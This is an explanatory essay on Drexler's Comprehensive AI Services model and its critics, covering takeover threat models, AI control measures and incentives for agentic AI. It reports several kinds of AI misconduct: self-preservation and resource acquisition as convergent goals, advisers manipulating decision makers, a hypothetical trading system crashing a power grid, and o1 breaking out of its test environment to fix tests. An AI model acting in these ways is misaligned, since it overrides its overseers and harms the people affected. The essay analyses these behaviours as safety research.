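# Comprehensive AI Services as an Alternative to a Unified AGI Agent

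## Superintelligence as one agent or as many services

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS, unrelated to the Center for AI Safety) is a model of what very capable artificial intelligence could look like and how engineers might develop it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that superintelligent-level ability, meaning performance better than the best humans at a given task, could come from a growing collection of systems that each do a limited job, including some that build further systems. He was arguing against the view that superintelligence must take the form of a single artificial mind.

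### The picture Drexler was answering

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. He was hopeful about this, and his paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. But he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and much of the later worry about superintelligence concerns that condition.

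Good's argument leaves open what does the designing, which could in principle be a laboratory full of software tools. Later writers mostly assumed it would be one system that rewrites itself and acts in the world as an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk with the same title as his report, Drexler (2018) offered a simple explanation for this assumption. Nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, and the only highly intelligent things anyone had met were people. If you reduce a person to the act of choosing, you get the rational agent of economics and decision theory.

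That agent has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the action *a* that maximizes the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*). Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that *a* leads to *o*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*. Suppose a delivery system assigns 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. The motorway gives an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of losing the parcel, for an expected utility of 8. The back road gives a 50% chance of arriving on time and a 50% chance of arriving late, for an expected utility of 7, so the system takes the motorway. If a lost parcel scores −10 instead, the motorway's expected utility drops to 6 and the system takes the back road.

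This model is popular because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that any agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions (such as preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C) chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Drexler points out that these conditions demand little, so a sufficiently rational machine need not be a utility maximizer in the alarming sense. A system meets them if it never does anything, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once and so cannot contradict itself. Whether a utility maximizer is alarming depends on what its utility function ranks, which could be translations of a single sentence or possible states of the world a thousand years from now.

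The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most influential account of superintelligence as a single agent in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book's argument about motivation depends on two theses from his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so he thinks the thesis would hold even if there were objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them. A system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He grants some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated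 goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns only which combinations are possible, not how likely a given goal is or how hard it would be to instil.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek many of the same means. Bostrom credits the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 of the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, he notes, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He discusses five convergent goals:

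- *Self-preservation.* An agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around.
- *Goal-content integrity.* An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has reason to prevent changes to them. There are exceptions, such as an agent that alters its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.
- *Cognitive enhancement.* Better reasoning leads to better decisions, though an agent with access to reliable expert advice might not need much intelligence of its own.
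- *Technological perfection.* Better technology turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
- *Resource acquisition.* Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any goal, and advanced technology makes them useful in more ways.

Together, the two theses lead to the classic worry, which does not require a superintelligence to be malicious. A superintelligence that wants only to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire resources without limit and to eliminate threats to itself. It might cooperate with people for years because cooperation yields the most digits, then stop when circumstances change and that is no longer true.

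Bostrom's argument that an agent would try to preserve itself assumes that its final goal "extends some way into the future". Drexler's model relies heavily on the idea that a useful system's goal need not do so. Whether short, limited tasks remove the motive to seek power is one of the most contested points in the dispute.

### What a service is

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another piece of software. An autonomous system that served only its own purposes would not be providing a service, and Drexler agrees that it would be better described in terms of goals and utility functions. The definition most people now use, from a glossary entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, is that an AI service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources, in bounded time.

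Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation system takes in one string of characters and outputs another. To do this at a superhuman level, it would need broad knowledge of the world, such as chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook, or history and human motives to translate a novel. But its task ends when the translation is finished. Drexler considers this a clear case of a system that could be superintelligent without being an agent.

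Drexler contrasts the services model with an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single general, self-modifying system that pursues open-ended goals in the world. The two differ in where new abilities come from. In an AGI agent, the same system acquires skills and uses them, and the part that acquires them is hidden from view. In the services model, these parts are separate. Drexler illustrates the separation with self-driving cars. Thousands of cars send their driving data to a central development process, where engineers use it to train a new version and then test it before every car downloads it. The fleet improves without any car modifying itself.

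Drexler's model includes agents. He calls a system an agent if it is best understood as pursuing goals, and if it plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car meets this definition, but it is also a service, because it drives to the address the passenger chose and then its task is done. The model has many such task-focused agents, which the development process produces alongside translators and theorem provers. The model does not need an agent that runs the development process for ends of its own.

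Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents". A coding system that works for ten minutes on a bug is plainly a service, but it is much less clear what to call one that works for a month on "make the company's software better", with permission to hire other systems and spend money. The boundary lies somewhere along a scale of duration, scope and freedom of action, so either side of the debate can easily claim a new product as evidence. It is therefore more useful to ask how long a system runs, what it can access, and who decides when it has finished than to ask whether it "is an agent".

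### Why "comprehensive" means "general"

Drexler is no less ambitious about AI than Bostrom. He too expects general intelligence, not just a large set of narrow tools, and states that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

The equivalence depends on one service, that of developing new services. Suppose a set of AI systems can translate, design aircraft and prove theorems, and a client asks for a task that none of them can do. If the set is comprehensive, it also includes systems that can work out what the client wants, then design, train and test a new system that does it. Drexler equates general intelligence with this open-ended ability to gain new abilities, which no single component needs to have.

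He supports this by distinguishing two senses of "intelligent". People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for already performing well. Learning and competence go together in humans, but machine learning developers routinely separate them. A training process does the learning, and the finished system can do its job without learning anything further. If the two can be separated, a collection of systems can be general even though each system is fixed.

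Both sides can therefore accept the same forecast about raw ability. Drexler's model allows for superintelligent performance across all tasks, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for all of this to happen quickly. It even includes a service that builds dangerous AGI agents for anyone who asks. The two sides disagree about how general ability is organized. Drexler says that anyone who claims an AGI agent could do something CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as infeasible or incoherent.

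The second option is still possible, though. Defining "comprehensive" to mean "general" shows that the idea is consistent, but not that anyone will assemble such a collection, or that it will work as well, as cheaply or as soon as a single general system. A critic can accept these definitions and still expect a single agent to reach general capability first.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Drexler intends the model both as a description of how AI develops and as advice about how it should. In the late 2010s, separate systems translated text, recognized faces, steered cars and beat Go champions, and AI tools were already automating parts of AI research, such as the search for better network designs. Drexler expected this pattern to extend to superintelligent-level services without a sudden break. He also advised developers to keep to the pattern deliberately, because with many separate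 systems, people can set some to compete with and check others.

Drexler considers it fortunate that his forecast for the industry matches his recommendation, because people are more likely to adopt a safety strategy that fits the industry's direction than one that impedes it. Still, either can fail without the other. If companies rush to build open-ended, self-modifying agents, the forecast was wrong, but the advice may be more urgent. If services win easily on commercial grounds, the advice was hardly necessary. Many arguments about CAIS make no progress because one person is attacking the forecast while the other is defending the recommendation.

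Drexler thinks somebody will probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it, since so many people want to. But he predicts that powerful AI services will come first, so any such agent would appear in a world that already has superintelligent-level systems to study and contain it.

### From shared documents to GPT-2

Drexler traces his interest in the subject to conversations around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee and told him to write his ideas down. By his own account, he then procrastinated for decades. In 2015 he wrote a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that, according to the institute, explored how to build broad problem-solving ability out of specialized modules. The 2019 report began as a series of Google Docs he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, mostly in response to debates among AI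 safety researchers. People discussed the drafts well before publication. In *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety* (2017), one reader found merit in the ideas but thought the texts far too confident about how AI would develop.

The institute published the collection in January 2019. It has forty loosely connected sections, and Drexler admits he made only a modest effort to make the terminology consistent, which explains some of the later confusion over what he meant by "agent".

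A month later, OpenAI released the first paper on GPT-2, a language model that became an early landmark in the development of foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Drexler had expected separate specialized systems to supply separate services, and had doubted that one undifferentiated system would be the best way to get, say, both witty conversation and skilful driving. But a single foundation model can translate, write code, summarize documents and answer medical questions.

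The dispute comes down to three questions, and the evidence on each has changed a great deal since 2019. Will developers build many bounded systems and combine them as needed, or one general system that does everything itself? Would the services approach be safe, or would dangerous goals still arise, either within a single component or from interactions between components? And if it worked as Drexler hoped, what would the world be like when people, companies and governments could all buy superintelligent help with whatever they wanted?

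## The case for AI services

Drexler argues that practical jobs have limits, that developers can build those limits into the systems that do the jobs, and that someone who can get any job done this way has little reason to want a single autonomous agent. He does not assume that advanced AI will be weak, or that anyone will understand what goes on inside it.

### Four limits on a job

A service is defined by limits on its task, resources and time. In sections 8 and 23 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler adds a limit on scope, meaning where a system may act and which side effects people will accept. Self-driving software has all four limits. Its task is to reach one address, its time is the length of the trip, its resources are one car and its onboard computer, and its scope is the car's path through particular streets. Drexler expects research systems to have the same kinds of limits,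 so a system for studying cancer biology would run experiments in particular laboratories.

Limits on task, time and resources each prevent problems that the others don't. "Translate this novel as well as possible" is a narrow task, but a capable enough system could always find a use for another data centre. Adding "by Friday, on this computer" prevents this. Limits on time and resources are not enough without a limit on the task, because a program can delete a company's records in a second with almost no computing power.

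Translation is Drexler's model case for separating a system's knowledge from its task, because translation systems came to encode more and more while still taking in text and returning text. In section 21 he follows Google's systems up to 2017. One, trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs, approached the quality of average human translators. Researchers then trained a single model, no larger than the one for a single language pair, to translate both ways between twelve pairs, and it came reasonably close to the best dedicated models. Inside the multilingual systems, sentences with the same meaning had similar numerical codes whatever language they came from, which suggests that the systems had learned something about meaning.

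Nobody had to define translation formally to build a system that translates, because the training examples, the scoring rule and the limits on computing power defined the job implicitly. This matters because a standard worry about superintelligence is that people cannot state exactly what they want from it. Drexler thinks many other jobs will follow the same pattern, from driving cars to engineering a city's transport, though he calls the full range an open question. Translation is an easy case, since one input leads to one output and anyone who reads both languages can spot a mistake. Drexler also warns that the same broad knowledge could create enormous risks in the hands of autonomous corporations that maximize profit without constraint.

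Besides its visible jobs, a large enterprise needs someone to consult users, choose and configure systems, supply them with resources, monitor their quality and upgrade them. In section 19.6, Drexler argues that these jobs also have natural limits, since each must finish without undue cost or delay. His argument is convincing for any single upgrade, but the sequence of upgrades has no natural end, so his claim is really that no single system needs to be responsible for the whole sequence.

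### Building a system and using it are separate jobs

Because learning and use are separate in the services model, a translation service does not need the ability to develop AI. In section I.6 Drexler sums this up as "stable systems build stable systems". His analogy is a brilliant scientist who loses the ability to form long-term memories. She could no longer learn, but people would still recognize her intelligence in her solutions.

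The same separation holds in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to numerical rewards for its behaviour. The training program assigns these rewards, and developers evaluate the training program. Once training ends, the system can do its job without receiving any reward. In section 18 Drexler therefore objects to treating the finished product as something that seeks reward.

Other AI systems may do much of the work of developing AI services, and Drexler argues that these development systems can also build and improve one another. Designing a better translator with a set amount of computing power and time is a bounded task, and so is designing a better designer. AI research could become largely automatic in this way without any system rewriting itself.

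There is a commercial reason to expect the separation to last. A self-driving car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with cars that share one training process. If *N* cars share training, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and each car carries 1/*N* of the training cost. If developers promptly correct each new kind of error, any particular car has at most a 1/*N* chance of encountering it. When Drexler wrote, Tesla was producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. At 30 miles a day each, they would cover three million miles daily, which would take a single car more than 270 years.

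Testing before release is less useful if a system keeps long-term notes or continues learning in use, because its behaviour can drift from what the developers tested.

Drexler thinks the habit of modelling AI on people also hides these options. An animal has to stay alive and learn from its own experience, while software can start on demand, finish a job and stop. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) traced the habit to the fact that every intelligence people had known arose through biological evolution.

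### How optimization narrows a system

Optimization means adjusting a system to score as highly as possible on some measure. Writers on AI risk often treat more of it as more dangerous. In section 8 Drexler replies that the danger depends on the measure. Engineers who optimize a car for racing end up with one that cannot carry a busload of passengers. For AI he asks that the measure cover a limited task and charge for both resources and unwanted effects. One way to write this is:

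score = quality of the work − λ × resources used − μ × side effects

The developers choose the weights λ and μ, and can set λ well above the actual price of computing power if they want a leaner system. Suppose two translation systems both earn 90 for quality, with λ equal to 1 and no side effects. One uses 10 units of computing power and scores 80. The other uses 5 more units to model its operators and their plans, and scores 75. Training and selection favour the leaner system. Drexler writes in section 11.6 that optimized components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination", and a stronger search for good designs removes such waste more reliably.

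In section 9.4 he says more carefully that a system might perform unknown tasks, but not tasks that are "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". That leaves room for off-task work that uses almost no resources, and for work that raises the score. Suppose that modelling the people who grade translations lets the second system please them and raises its quality mark from 90 to 98. Its score is now 83, so the same pressure that removed the extra modelling will preserve it. The argument is strong only when the score measures what people actually want and a system can't raise it some other way.

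Drexler also predicted that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Large language models can do both, because their developers optimize one model for many tasks at once. As he argued, efficiency still favors narrow systems for single-purpose products. Developers often make smaller, cheaper versions of a large model for particular jobs, but the underlying models are general.

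### Controls that work from the outside

Neural networks are opaque. Their developers can inspect every number inside and still not know what the numbers mean. Drexler assumes that this may never change, and in sections 9 and 12.7 he looks for controls that do not depend on it. He lists six:

- *Metering knowledge.* Developers decide what information goes into a system, both in training and in use. A system that knows physics but has never met language cannot deduce the text of a Wikipedia article.
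- *Distilling the model.* Developers train a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's performance on the task. The smaller model has less room for anything else.
- *Restarting from a checkpoint.* Operators save the system in a known state and return it to that state after a job, which lets them decide what it carries over to the next one.
- *Focused curricula.* Developers choose training material that produces a specialist.
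- *Combining specialists.* Several specialists handle a complex job together, and people can watch what passes between them.
- *Optimization as a constraint.* Developers charge for wasted effort, as in the translation example.

Limits on information carry through a chain of systems, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, even in a code that nobody can read. If developers train a system alongside an outside tool, such as a good physics simulator, training puts little pressure on it to develop an equivalent of its own, and its calls to the tool leave a record. Drexler would also monitor which services a system requests. A food-production system that requested help with synthesizing neurotoxins would trigger a warning, whatever was happening inside it.

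These controls limit what a system can do, which can make it less useful. A translator needs wide knowledge, so metering is ruled out for translation, the example the argument relies on most. Drexler recognizes this and relies on task-focused training for translation instead. Foundation models normally start with wide knowledge. Operators can still restrict their memory, tools and access to the world, but restarts become less practical when a job takes weeks and depends on what the system learned along the way. Drexler offers the controls as options and does not claim that any one of them will be necessary or sufficient.

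### Why AGI agents "offer no compelling value"

In sections 11 and 12, Drexler argues against two reasons to think the world might end up with AGI agents. The first is that self-improving AI might almost unavoidably turn into an AGI agent. The second is that AGI agents might be so uniquely valuable that people could hardly resist building them.

Drexler argues that agents are avoidable by pointing to the order of events in the usual takeover story. A system first becomes very good at building AI and only later becomes good enough at everything else to seize power. In between, its developers have an excellent AI-building tool that does not yet threaten the world. They already run a research process with many separate steps, so the natural move is to apply the tool to those steps. They could instead build the whole process into one self-modifying system, but they would have to choose to do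 that.

His answer to the idea that agents are irresistible can be set out in steps:

1. People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem.
2. No single job of this kind needs every possible ability.
3. People will keep wanting new jobs done, and that requires a general ability to build new systems.
4. Any technology that could produce a self-improving AGI agent could more easily supply that general ability as a set of development services.
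5. Services could therefore provide all the practical value that an AGI agent could.
6. An AGI agent would be harder to build and would bring risks that services avoid.
7. So there is no compelling practical reason to build one.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Drexler defends it in section 13 by arguing that an AGI agent would need all the same functions as the services, plus the machinery to fit them inside one autonomous system. Self-improvement, for example, consists of AI research and development. The weak point is the assumption that integration takes extra work. If one training run produces broad ability with less effort than engineers need to assemble it from parts, much of the integration requires no separate work. Even then, a broadly able model is not yet an AGI agent, because someone would still have to give it open-ended goals and the power to modify itself.

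A buyer might also want an agent to avoid ordering services one by one. Drexler answers that coordinating other services behind a seamless interface is itself a service, so the buyer would see something that behaves like a helpful AGI agent. He acknowledges a limit to step 1, which is that scientific curiosity and an old ambition to build human-like minds will push people towards AGI agents whatever their practical value. He thinks military and economic competition are stronger forces, and that they reward results, which services can deliver.

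### A worked example: designing a bridge

In Section 26, Drexler applies the model to engineering design, a harder test than translation because the system has to understand the physical world, make plans and talk with people. Bostrom worried about systems with exactly these abilities, because even a machine that only answered questions might use people as unwitting tools. Drexler sketches how such a system could work as a set of parts. A town council might use it to design a footbridge, for example.

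A conversational part talks with the councillors, looks at their sketches and writes an informal description of a bridge that wheelchair users can cross, that suits the old town and that the council can afford. Another part translates this into a technical specification, with figures for span, slope, load and cost, and goes back to the council when the description leaves something open. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates each one under heavy crowds and high winds, scores it against the specification, and uses the results to produce better candidates. A library stores promising designs in a form that later projects can reuse. Screening systems check the best designs for faults and compare them with rival proposals, and the council chooses.

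The tasks suggest what developers would reward each part for:

| Part | What it produces | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | An informal description | Matching what the council meant |
| Specification | Measurable requirements | Capturing the description accurately |
| Generate and test | Candidate designs | Performing well in simulation, at low computing cost |
| Library | Reusable past designs | Finding relevant designs quickly |
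| Screening | A checked shortlist | Catching faults before construction |

The core of the bridge-design system does optimize, and it may do so with superhuman skill. Given requirements *r*, it looks for the design *d* that maximizes the simulated score *S*(*d*, *r*). An agent in decision theory ranks its own possible actions by everything that might follow from them, whereas the design system compares only bridge designs. Bribing a councillor is not among the options it searches, so it cannot raise the score. The score also doesn't depend on whether anyone builds the winning design.

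The systems that develop these parts also have limited tasks. Basic research systems earn approval for useful algorithms and components, and application builders earn it for design tools that work well. The builders use experience from finished bridges to improve the next release. Drexler concludes that no component is tasked with optimizing its own structure or the state of the world. He adds that this arrangement is no more complicated than an AGI agent that designs bridges, since human engineers divide the work in much the same way and the agent would have to do all of it internally.

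The conversational part deserves more suspicion than the rest because it can affect the world by persuading people. Drexler addresses this in section 25. Let *p* be the chance that the council accepts a proposal and *v* the value of the result if it does, with rejection worth nothing. If developers optimize an adviser for results, it will maximize *p* × *v*. Suppose a plain design has a value of 10 and a 50% chance of acceptance, while a flashier one has a value of 8 and a 90% chance. The adviser recommends the flashy design because its expected value is 7.2, compared with 5 for the plain one. Overselling either design would also raise the adviser's score. If developers instead score the adviser only on *v*, the value given acceptance, it recommends the plain design, and manipulating the council doesn't raise its score.

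This solution is neat but fragile, because a developer who trains an adviser on customer ratings is again rewarding it for getting its advice accepted. Drexler expects competition to push developers in that direction, since the most seductive advisers may sell best, just as false stories can get more attention than true ones.

The same approach extends to jobs much broader than building a bridge. In a draft paper, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies AI risk, imagined a superintelligent system assigned to cure cancer. It might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, because nothing in its goal rules these things out. In section 28, Drexler replies that no realistic developer would treat cancer research as one task for one system. The research consists of building models, running experiments, reviewing proposals, allocating money and treating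 patients, and different systems could help with each. Law and institutional rules already require human oversight of experiments on living subjects and of clinical practice. His reply is weaker if a single system ends up managing all of these activities, which depends as much on how people organize research as on AI.

### Who makes the big decisions

Competition could still force people to hand over control. In section 27 Drexler accepts this for tactical decisions. A missile-defence system or a trading program has to react faster than any person can, and whoever insists on approving each move will lose. But strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and less clear criteria, usually allow more time. "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options", he writes, and a person can choose among them.

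People can deliberate slowly about a plan that machines or officers will carry out quickly. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which provides for an overwhelming response within a very short time. If surprised, a leader could scan a menu of good options and pick one by instinct, and a strategy could grant extra flexibility in advance for extraordinary circumstances. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

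This is plausible as a prediction about who signs the order, but less informative about who shapes the decision. A leader who has thirty seconds to choose from an AI system's menu depends heavily on how the system drew up the menu. Drexler wants menus that show the costs, benefits and risks of several options, none of which beats another in every respect. Such menus give the leader a real choice if the estimates are honest and the leader has time to read them.

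In section 22, Drexler proposes training models to predict how people would judge an action or event. These models of human approval are meant to catch bad options before they reach anyone. He credits the idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who remarked that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. News, novels, court records and advice columns could serve as training material, and members of the public could try to fool the model with difficult cases.

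A planning system would check its proposals against a model of human approval. For a footbridge, the model might predict anger at a design that blocked the only ambulance route, and the system would drop it. If the model predicted that people would care about something but couldn't predict whether they would approve, the system would ask. Large language models, which learn from much the same material as an approval model would, can already make many such predictions. Drexler acknowledges that an approval model can reject a bad plan and still overlook an accident. It might predict how people would react to a flooded cellar without predicting that the bridge's foundations will flood one. He thinks approval may be fairly simple to model for driving, but possibly intractable for projects that affect society broadly, where people disagree about what they want.

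### The limits Drexler accepts

Drexler ends his argument that AGI agents offer no compelling value with his two main concessions, in section 12.10. He grants that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that someone will probably build an AGI agent unless others prevent it. He also says that AGI could branch off from the development of AI services, and that these services would make it easier to build. His case against AGI agents concerns the practical motives of most buyers, which a single determined builder could ignore.

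The builder might not intend to make an AGI agent. In section 18.9, Drexler imagines a reinforcement learning system with internet access and the goal of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's shares will fall, then spread false news or crash a power grid to make them fall. Nothing in the technology would force its owners to limit the task, keep development separate from use or penalize side effects. Drexler says that possible controls do not by themselves prevent accidents or abuse, and that staying on the safe path will require a better understanding of the conditions that make AI dangerous.

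## The critics' case, and how the report was received

Drexler's argument assumes that bounded services can do whatever an open-ended agent could do for its owner. His best critics mostly agree that services would be safer, but they doubt this assumption. If agents learn better, work faster or earn more, developers will have reason to build them despite the risk, and a world of services may be only a stage on the way to a world of agents.

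### Why a tool might do better as an agent

The best-known version of this argument, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, predates Drexler's report. It responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a tool calculates which action would score best and shows the user the answer, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then acts on it. Gwern replied that agents would outcompete tools because they are more useful and become more intelligent.

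Agents are more useful than tools because people want results, and a tool supplies only advice. Someone looking up directions, for example, would rather be driven there. People also slow the process down. Suppose a program analyses a deal in five minutes and a person takes another five to approve it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a better program needs only one minute, removing the person makes it six times as fast, so the incentive to remove people grows as the AI improves. Eventually, the person may also make the results worse. When people began playing chess with computer help, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

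The claim about intelligence is less obvious. A system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature at which an alloy cracks, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing temperatures at random would take about a thousand tests, while a system that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs ten. Gwern finds similar advantages throughout machine learning when systems can choose which parts of an input to attend to, which examples to train on, and how to lay out the network itself. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves from human games. It then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games did not contain.

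Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to do so. He admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, and he expects law and the fear of disasters to slow their adoption.

Drexler's services can be more autonomous than the tools Gwern criticizes. Gwern summarizes Drexler's report as a case for narrow tools winning economically, but the services model includes self-driving cars and other agents that act without asking permission at each step. It also allows one system to pick training examples for another. Gwern's evidence shows that letting software make decisions at many levels is useful. He and Drexler disagree about whether one system has to make all of those decisions.

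Large language models have since provided evidence for both sides. They learned most of what they know from text that they did not select, which counts against Gwern's claim about learning. Developers then connected them to browsers and command lines, as his economic argument predicts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them, because training a system to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. They cite OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. o1 exceeded its intended scope, but it was still doing its assigned task, so the case is weak evidence that training gives systems goals of their own.

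### Services first, then something like an agent

AI safety researcher Richard Ngo responded to the report in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (12 January 2019), after several conversations with Drexler. He agrees that services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that outdoes humans at nearly everything. For example, a service might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough for most cases without understanding the law as they do. But he objects that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

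He gives four reasons to expect the first strongly superhuman general system to be an agent:

- *The human precedent.* Humans are the only known general intelligence. They pursue open-ended goals, and they learned by interacting fairly freely with the world. Developers who train agents in simulated worlds may get something similar, even if they sell it as a service.
- *Tasks that don't split.* While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He can't see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. A system could still have modules, but he expects training to design them better than people can.
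- *Shared abilities.* People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If services do too, merging them is more efficient, and a merged system that picks up new tasks quickly doesn't need retraining for each one.
- *Habit.* Researchers think in terms of individuals with goals, and may favour designs that fit.

The argument from habit is the weakest. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, pointed out that AI researchers have often built systems without anything like an agent in mind. He also thought the history of technology was a better guide than evolution. Ngo answered that no past technology could perform every human task, however its makers organized it. Neither analogy settles much, and the argument about tasks that can't be split up matters more.

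Even if services come first, Ngo expects them to merge. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategy or another's execution, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The combined system may then receive an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Someone also has to combine the services for each new job. An overseer that could do this for any job would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and enough time to finish long projects, so the limits that suit a translation service would suit it badly.

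Shah replied that a human executive could stay in charge without much loss, because AI advisers would do most of the work and the executive would only have to check that the plan made sense. Ngo compared this person to a board of directors with a finger over the stop button, while the AI does the executive's job. Ngo's argument is stronger unless the executive can tell a good plan from a bad one, which gets harder as the advisers improve. The central question is whether developers can build the overseer itself out of bounded services and still compete.

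Ngo is less confident that safety researchers should concentrate on unbounded agents even if services come first. He thinks such agents will eventually overtake services, and that global coordination can't be relied on to prevent them. He also notes that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, more than the 4.5 removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths. He allows that his conclusion would change if research on services were much more productive. It might be, because by Shah's count only one person was working on services at the time, compared with tens to hundreds on agents.

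### One trained system against many assembled parts

Shah, who published a summary of the report in January 2019, disagreed with Drexler mainly over end-to-end training, in which developers adjust a whole system at once according to its final result instead of building each part separately. In image recognition and language processing, this method had beaten systems that engineers designed piece by piece, and Shah expected the same to happen with general ability. He thought services would come first because structured systems need less computing power, but that a unified agent would later outperform them at most tasks.

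Drexler answered in emails that Shah published with his permission. He argued that end-to-end training suits a task with one path from input to result, but that a broad set of tasks has many such paths. Organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct connections, so a system gains little by merging them. He also argued that whatever joins different abilities inside a unified agent could equally join separate services.

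Shah granted that structured systems cope better with situations unlike their training, but he held that an integrated system would do better on any particular task given enough data, computing power and model capacity. About two years later he refined this view, arguing that at any given time structured systems handle the most complex tasks. As resources grow, integrated systems take over those tasks, and people build new structured systems for harder ones. If he is right, both kinds of system will be common at the same time, so looking at the industry at one moment won't show which approach is winning.

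The disagreement affects safety because several of Drexler's controls rely on people knowing what passes between services. In the emails, he allowed services to exchange codes that people can't read and to train together on tasks they often share. Shah replied that the more developers integrate services in this way, the less anyone can infer about what each one knows. The central question between Drexler and Shah is therefore how much performance developers must give up to keep the boundaries between services readable.

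Shah also thought Drexler had said too little about systems that learn while in use. People can enter an unfamiliar field and soon do well in it. An algorithm that could do the same would not need a development service to build a new system for each task. It could also learn what a dangerous plan required without first trying it and failing. Shah's example was a system that prepares to engineer a pandemic by reading genetics textbooks. Drexler's separation of learning from use gives developers little warning if the finished product can teach itself this way.

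### Why a builder might not wait

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, disputed Drexler's timetable. In section 32 of the report, Drexler expects people to use superintelligent services to prepare defences before anyone has built a hostile agent. Dai saw no reason to expect such a period, because as soon as the services were good enough, somebody could connect them into an agent or use them to design one. Drexler's claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value doesn't resolve this objection, because the chance to take over the world before others have prepared is a compelling motive for some people.

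Shah suggested that Drexler might think a new agent would be little stronger than the services already around it. Dai replied that Drexler would not then have needed to discuss defences against agents at length. Shah then tried to show why agents should be harder to build. In his example, one service thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another carries out the next step. Both have bounded tasks, and Shah thought that together they would have no reason to seek power.

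Dai asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. A planner that stops after an hour can still write a plan that involves deceiving anyone who might interfere, or killing everybody. Shah conceded that he had been wrong, but argued that the danger would then lie in a plan, which people might find easier to deal with than a goal hidden inside an agent. That helps if someone reads the plan, but Dai was imagining a builder in a hurry who had removed that step. Both agreed that the crux was whether agents would arrive long enough after services for people to prepare.

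Drexler treats the main human problem as what people might choose to do with powerful services. Dai also feared that the model might encourage developers to think "I'm just developing an AI service" and leave safety to somebody else. He expected the protective services to arrive late, because predicting how a new technology will disrupt society takes broad judgement and there are few past cases to train on, while narrow problem solvers can increase the danger without that judgement. Shah hoped that developers would add services to anticipate these problems, but admitted he couldn't say how to build them. If Dai is right about the order in which services arrive, a world of services could be dangerous even if each one works as intended.

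### The owner who wants money

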